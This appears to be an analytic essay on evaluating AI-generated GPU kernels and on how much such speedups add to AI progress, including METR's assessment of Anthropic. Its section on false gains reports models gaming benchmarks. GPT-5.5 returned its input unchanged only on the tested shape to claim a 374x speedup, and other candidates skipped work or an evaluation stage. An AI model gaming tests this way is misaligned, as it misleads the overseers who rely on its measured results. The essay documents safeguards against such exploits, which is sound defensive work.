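A speedup can't be real if the measured time is shorter than the hardware allows. An operation that reads 4 gigabytes and writes 4 gigabytes on a B200, whose memory moves 8 terabytes per second, takes at least a millisecond, so a kernel measured at 0.05 milliseconds can't have done the work. But this check rarely catches an exploit, because most exploits leave the measured time above the minimum. A kernel that skips a third of its work can still take much longer than the minimum.

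Reviewers can also look for code that has no effect. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) found kernels that the program never called, and others whose results it ignored. An automatic check of which code the program can reach catches some of these, and a second language model reads the code to look for the rest.

### Correct only on the tested inputs

A kernel can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that the evaluator never tries. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from GPT-5.5. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. KernelBench's test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the right output was always identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel returned its input unchanged and scored a 374x speedup.

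The kernel did this only when the input had exactly the shape used in the test, and ran a correct ReLU for any other shape. It would therefore have passed every test on additional shapes, which would have made it look better.

Zhang and colleagues instead kept the input shapes and changed the values. They ran each kernel on the original inputs, on those inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on the inputs with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs exposed the most failures.

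Other kernels fail because of rounding. One way to calculate a variance is to subtract the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which needs only one pass through the data. For the numbers 10,000 and 10,002, the square of the mean is 100,020,001 and the mean of the squares is 100,020,002, so the variance is 1. But a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits, so both values round to 100,020,000 and the computed variance is 0. The same formula may work well on test inputs between 0 and 1.

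This matters more in training than in many other programs. Activations and gradients change over a run, so a kernel that is correct in the first hour can receive very different values in the second week. A small error may also leave the model slightly worse without stopping the run, and the timings would not show the cause.

### The best of a thousand timings

Timing noise can mislead a search just as noisy training scores can, by making a candidate look faster than the baseline when it isn't. Suppose a search produces 1,000 correct candidates that all run at the baseline's speed, and times each one once with a random error of 1% (one standard deviation). About one measurement in 740 will be more than 3% too fast, so 1,000 measurements will usually include at least one. On average, the best candidate will appear 3.2% faster than the baseline.

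The remedy is to time the winner again and ignore the score that made it the winner. The new timing error is independent of the old one, so if the program is no faster, its measured gain falls to zero on average. A single new timing can still be off by a percent or two. Averaging 25 new timings reduces the typical error from 1% to 1%/√25, or 0.2%, so a false gain of 3% would almost certainly disappear.

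Noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 1,000 candidates is truly 1% faster, it has less than a 2% chance of getting the best score in a single round of timing. Retiming only the winner would then correctly reject it but still miss the real improvement. If the search averages 25 timings for every candidate, the best of the useless ones appears only about 0.65% faster, and the real improvement comes first about 95% of the time. Retiming only a large group of promising candidates takes fewer runs.

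A lucky score does further harm if the database keeps it, because later programs then have to beat it. A program that is truly 2% faster will measure above the recorded 3.2% only about one time in nine.

Errors of this size are too small to explain the 23% gain on the Gemini kernel. But they could easily produce gains like the 0.4% to 3.5% by which Nvidia's agent beat cuDNN, so it matters that the team repeated those measurements ten times.

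Repeating a measurement doesn't remove an error that is the same each time. If the candidate always runs on a cooler chip than the baseline, even a thousand timings won't correct for it. Lin and colleagues fix the GPU's clock speed and empty one of its caches before every timed run, so that no kernel benefits from data left there by an earlier one. They time each kernel 50 times in each of three trials, after warm-up runs. Alternating between the baseline and the candidate on the same chip would remove more of this kind of error.

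### Narrow tests and weak baselines

A program can also be fast only on the cases used in the search. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used OpenEvolve on several computer systems problems, including scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When the evaluator used only one pattern of machine availability, the evolved programs did worse on other patterns.

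If a company trains one model with fixed matrix shapes, a kernel that works only for those shapes may be exactly what it needs. But the gain is false when someone reports it for shapes the search never tried, which is why Google held some shapes out of the search in the Gemini experiment.

Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use, because each time engineers change the search after seeing the results, they pass some information about the tests into it. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying bug.

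The choice of baseline can distort a measured speedup more than any exploit. In the standard KernelBench comparison, PyTorch multiplies matrices in full 32-bit precision and leaves the GPU's fast matrix units unused. A single setting switches on a slightly less precise mode that is up to eight times as fast. If the baseline leaves this setting off, a generated kernel could show a large speedup merely by calling Nvidia's library with the faster mode on.

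Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on for the baseline and added their hidden tests. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch. The setting alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, the hidden tests alone 11.6%, and both together 2.4%.

Language models may still be able to write fast kernels. Each model had only five independent tries per task, with no feedback and no search. In a 16-bit format, where PyTorch uses the matrix units by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for combined operations averaged a speedup of 1.63.

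### What the safeguards catch

Cheng and colleagues advise testing on varied workloads, combining several measures (such as correctness, speed and robustness) and adding tests designed to break the candidate. They learned this partly from candidates that scored well by skipping a stage of the evaluation. They also recommend staged tests like AlphaEvolve's, ending with the real system. Most of the false gains above have a matching safeguard, but none of the safeguards is complete:

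| False gain | Main safeguard | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel skips the work | Expert review, a physical speed limit and a timer the candidate can't reach | New exploits that stay within the limit |
| Wrong results on untested inputs | Random inputs with varied sizes and signs, checked against a reference | Errors on rare values |
| Luck in the timing | Fresh, repeated timing | A constant difference between machines |
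| Fit to the tested shapes | Held-out shapes | Shapes that a future model will use |
| Weak baseline | Comparison with the best tuned alternative | Better code that nobody has written |
| A faster kernel but no faster run | Measurement after deployment | Slow damage to the model's quality |

Review is necessary because nobody can list every exploit in advance, but reviewers make mistakes. After the hidden tests and the better baseline, 453 of Zhang and colleagues' kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models checked these kernels and agreed that six were suspect. People found that four of the six were exploits and two were legitimate. This count would not include exploits that both models missed. Lin and colleagues require a human review before any kernel becomes a new baseline, because new exploits still turn up occasionally.

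Measuring the whole system defeats many tricks at once. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into the software that companies use to run language models, then measures how quickly and accurately the model answers. The timer runs in a separate process that the kernel can't alter. Work hidden from a kernel timer still delays the answer, and a stored result can't be reused when the next request is different.

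A whole-system test also reveals problems that a kernel timer doesn't measure, such as higher memory use. Of the correct kernels that GPT-5.5 wrote for KernelBench, 28% needed more memory than PyTorch. Memory is scarce in training, so a faster kernel that needs more of it could force engineers to use smaller batches or spread the model over more chips.

Training speedups are fairly easy to measure precisely because training repeats the same step many times. Suppose step times vary randomly by 5%, and engineers run 10,000 steps with each of the old and new kernels, switching between them every few hundred steps. The error in the difference is then about 0.07%, small enough to confirm a 1% saving.

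Damage to the model is harder to detect. A program that meets Klarna's requirement of reproducible training gives the same result twice, but that result could be wrong both times. Meta's stricter requirement, that a kernel match its reference bit for bit, covers only the test inputs. The most direct check is to train the model with and without the change and compare the losses, as Fan and colleagues did for a trillion tokens. For the largest models, a full comparison would cost far more than a 1% speedup saves, so developers must rely on shorter runs and watch the loss after they deploy the change.

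## How much do such gains add to the pace of AI progress?

The 1% saving on Gemini is worth about a day and a half of progress, at the best current estimate of how fast AI training is becoming more efficient. Searching for better kernels can still be a very good investment, because it costs far less than a frontier training run.

### From percentages to days

Researchers usually describe progress in AI software by how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. If it falls by a factor of R each year, a saving of x (0.01 for 1%) equals

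365 × ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln R

days of progress. Some analyses have assumed R = 3. A 1% saving then equals 3.3 days, and the 11% that Karpathy's agent took off nanochat's training time equals between five and six weeks.

The estimate of three is probably too low. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates about 10, based on newer models that match older ones with less computation. But its individual comparisons give figures from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

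| Yearly fall in the computation needed | A 1% saving equals | An 11% saving equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the range) | 5.3 days | 61 days |
| 3-fold (older assumption) | 3.3 days | 39 days |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 1.6 days | 18 days |
| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 0.9 days | 11 days |

The faster training improves anyway, the less time any one saving is worth.

Even this range may be too narrow. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can be used to compare old models with new ones. In its newsletter, Epoch AI also takes seriously Parker Whitfill's objection that a common method assumes all developers have equally good software at any given time. Correcting this could make estimated progress up to nine times slower. If the full correction applied to the threefold rate, a 1% saving would be worth a month of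 progress.

R covers only algorithmic gains, and a faster kernel is a systems gain. It affects a run as 1% more chips would. The conversion still works because both kinds of gain let a developer train a slightly better model for the same money.

The size of a gain can change with scale, so a gain measured on a small model may not count in full. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Most of the other improvements the study tested had small effects that did not grow with scale. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the results imply a 2.23-fold improvement per year, much slower than tenfold. Most of the progress the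 study measured came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

The agents' discoveries so far look more like the small improvements than like the transformer, and the gains from some could shrink in larger training runs. Suppose nanochat's 11% saving halved with every hundredfold increase in training computation, a rate invented for illustration. On a run the size of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200,000 times as large, the saving would be under 2%. At the tenfold rate, that is about three days of progress instead of 18.

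### When a search pays for itself

A search costs money for the language model, the tests and the people who set it up. If this totals S, and the search cuts the cost C of each training run by a fraction x, it pays for itself after S/(xC) runs.

The two hypothetical searches below both aim to improve a $100 million training run. The hourly prices of $2.50 for a GPU and $119 for an expert come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models plan experiments.

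| | Kernel search | Search for a better learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,000 at $0.45 each | 1,000 at $100 each |
| Expert time | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Larger tests | None | 20 at $100,000 and 3 at $1 million |
| Total cost | About $13,000 | About $5.1 million |
| Saving that pays for the search in one run | 0.013% | 5.1% |

Each kernel candidate takes 500 seconds on an accelerator and costs ten cents for the language model. Each candidate in the other search gets a 40-hour proxy run on one GPU. The larger tests, at 0.1% and then 1% of the full run's cost, check whether the best candidates still help on bigger models. These tests account for almost all of the search's cost.

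A kernel search that saves 1% of this run saves $1 million, nearly 80 times what the search cost. Even if only one search in twenty found such a saving, it would cover the cost of all twenty. By contrast, a 1% improvement to the learning method would take six runs to recover its cost. An 11% improvement would do so in the first run, provided the gain was as large at full size.

Manual kernel work is also profitable, since three months of an expert's time, about 500 hours, costs $60,000, a small fraction of $1 million. Automation saves little in wages, but it frees a scarce specialist and delivers the faster kernel sooner. If a run lasts 100 days and the new kernel is ready only on day 50, half of the saving is lost.

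Experiments and later training runs add to the return. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, so a 1% saving across all of it would have been worth $50 million. However, a kernel saves time only in work that uses it, and a tiling rule may lose its advantage on the next chip. If engineers would have found the same improvement six months later, only six months of savings should count.

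For a company whose model costs $50,000 to train, the same kernel search would pay for itself after 26 training runs if it saved 1% on each, or after one run at Klarna's 50% saving.

### Twenty savings of 1%

Separate savings multiply. Twenty savings of 1%, each measured against the program at that point, reduce the cost of a run to 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 of the original, a total saving of 18%. At the tenfold rate, this equals 32 days of progress.

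The savings have to be independent. Two edits that each hide the same wait for data won't save it twice.

Repeatedly speeding up the same component saves less time with each round. By the earlier estimate, the Gemini kernel took 5.3% of training time, and making it 23% faster saved 1%. A second 23% speedup would save 0.8% of the original training time, and a third 0.7%. Ten such speedups would save only 4.6% in total.

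Hardware limits would probably end the series much sooner. A kernel that already reaches 78% of a chip's peak speed, like the one in JAX's guide, can become at most 28% faster. One speedup of 23% would bring it to 96% of peak, leaving too little room for a second speedup of that size.

The same limit applies to all systems gains on a given chip. If training uses 35% of peak speed, as in the Llama 3 example at the start, perfect code would make training 2.9 times as fast. That would save the company a huge amount of money, but at the tenfold rate it equals about five and a half months of progress, and it can happen only once. New chips and less precise arithmetic raise the limit, and algorithmic gains aren't subject to it.

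### A self-improvement loop or ordinary engineering?

Gemini helped speed up its own training, and a better Gemini should be better at finding the next speedup. Google encourages this view. In their review of AlphaEvolve's first year, Novikov and colleagues expect the next breakthroughs to come from algorithms that "learn, evolve and optimize themselves". They quote Jeff Dean on "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". They report that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a cache should discard, a task that had previously taken people months.

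In the usual model, which Epoch AI's newsletter explains, whether such a loop accelerates depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and this number is 0.5. One doubling of efficiency then leads to another half a doubling, then a quarter, and the process fades out after two doublings in total. If the number is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

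At 0.5, the Gemini saving would eventually grow from 1% to about 2%, or from a day and a half of progress to three days. This estimate is generous because it comes from a model in which AI does all the research.

One argument for seeing these gains as ordinary engineering is that research still needs people and machines. Davis objected that AlphaEvolve handles only problems a program can score, and that people have to choose those problems and write the evaluators. Anthropic sees a similar limit in Claude, which can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing what to pursue.

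O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that experiments are the bottleneck in AI progress. AI can cut the time for writing and debugging code from days to hours, but testing an idea still takes cluster time, power and clean data, so engineers who code faster end up waiting for hardware.

A formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, gives both sides something to calculate with:

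pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45,

where L is research labor, human or AI, and E is the compute available for experiments. Ten times as much labor makes progress 3.5 times as fast, so limited compute slows the loop without stopping it.

The formula also applies to the months of engineering that AlphaEvolve saved. If tuning kernels takes 2% of a developer's research labor (an invented share) and becomes 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by about 1.1%. If the work becomes only seven times as fast, the gain is still 1.0%, so the estimate barely depends on whether Google saved months or weeks. To speed up research much more, AI has to take over far more of the work than kernel tuning.

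Faster kernels also make experiments cheaper. If a code search cuts the cost of all experiments by 1%, E is in effect 1% larger and software progress speeds up by 0.45%, which adds between one and two days of progress per year. This matters most if experiments are the main constraint. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on experimental compute, and allows for new ideas getting harder to find. In such a model, AlphaEvolve's faster kernels still contribute to progress, but the engineering time it saves has no direct effect.

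Efficiency could also become more valuable if leading AI companies can no longer expand their compute as quickly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown. Once they hold a much larger share of that total, their compute growth will depend more closely on how fast the industry can produce new chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

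The best direct evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

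METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, an internal index that combines many benchmarks, gives a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

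Outsiders can check only part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. If the runs supplied 40% of the earlier growth (an invented figure) and kept growing at the old pace, software would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Cotra's own estimate, allowing for uncertainty about AI's role, is two to three times.

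To convert the software speedup into growth in labor, Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally. Labor then has to grow by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Because each further improvement takes more work to find, she raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

This estimate assumes that experimental compute keeps growing at its old rate, which Tadepalli disputes. A company whose researchers became much more productive would have good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A rough version of the calculation gives a similar answer. If labor and experimental compute both grew by the same extra factor, labor would account for 55% of the resulting speedup under Greenblatt's formula, and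 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as a sign that the loop is already under way. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better successors with little human help. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts RSI less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also points out that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. O'Shei concludes more modestly from the same figures that the tools are clearly useful to the people building AI.

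METR's findings make the strictest version of the compute argument hard to defend. If experiments set a fixed limit on progress, faster researchers could not have contributed much to a doubling. Tadepalli's version fits the findings better because, in it, AI can speed up research while extra compute keeps experiments from becoming a bottleneck.

This evidence doesn't show how much code evolution contributes, because the index measures the models produced by the whole research process, and AI could have improved any part of it. A single 1% saving would also be too small to detect in such data. In a year when software improves tenfold, it would raise the pace by only about 0.4%, while METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times.

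### Getting more out of each experiment

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results, which is closer to what a code search has to do. The model describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent writes the code and runs it on a single H100 GPU. Every model and human expert uses the same coding agent. The eight tasks include selecting training data and training small language models, and each has a limit of 40 GPU-hours.

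The score is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the GPU, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

A multiplier of 2.3 is far more than any kernel is likely to provide. If it applied to all of a frontier developer's experiments and acted like extra compute in Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be about 45% faster. That is a big assumption, because the multiplier measures time saved on one GPU, while frontier experiments use many chips at once, and because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick, reliable scores.

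The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models' speed at reaching an expert's result is improving faster than their ability to go beyond it.

Their ideas are also fairly conventional. A language model sorted 540 of the submissions by originality and found no component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs found none either. But the human experts did not invent anything in these runs either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed a known method substantially.

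In a smaller test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the two models tested had to build their own measure of progress. The models' compute multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Code evolution would be at least as vulnerable, since it relies on an evaluator to choose which programs to keep.

TasteVal can't show whether a pool of programs would use the same compute better than a single agent does. Forty GPU-hours is enough for 480 five-minute experiments of the kind autoresearch runs, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not include an evolutionary search. They also keep the tasks private to prevent models from training on them, so other researchers can't run the comparison.
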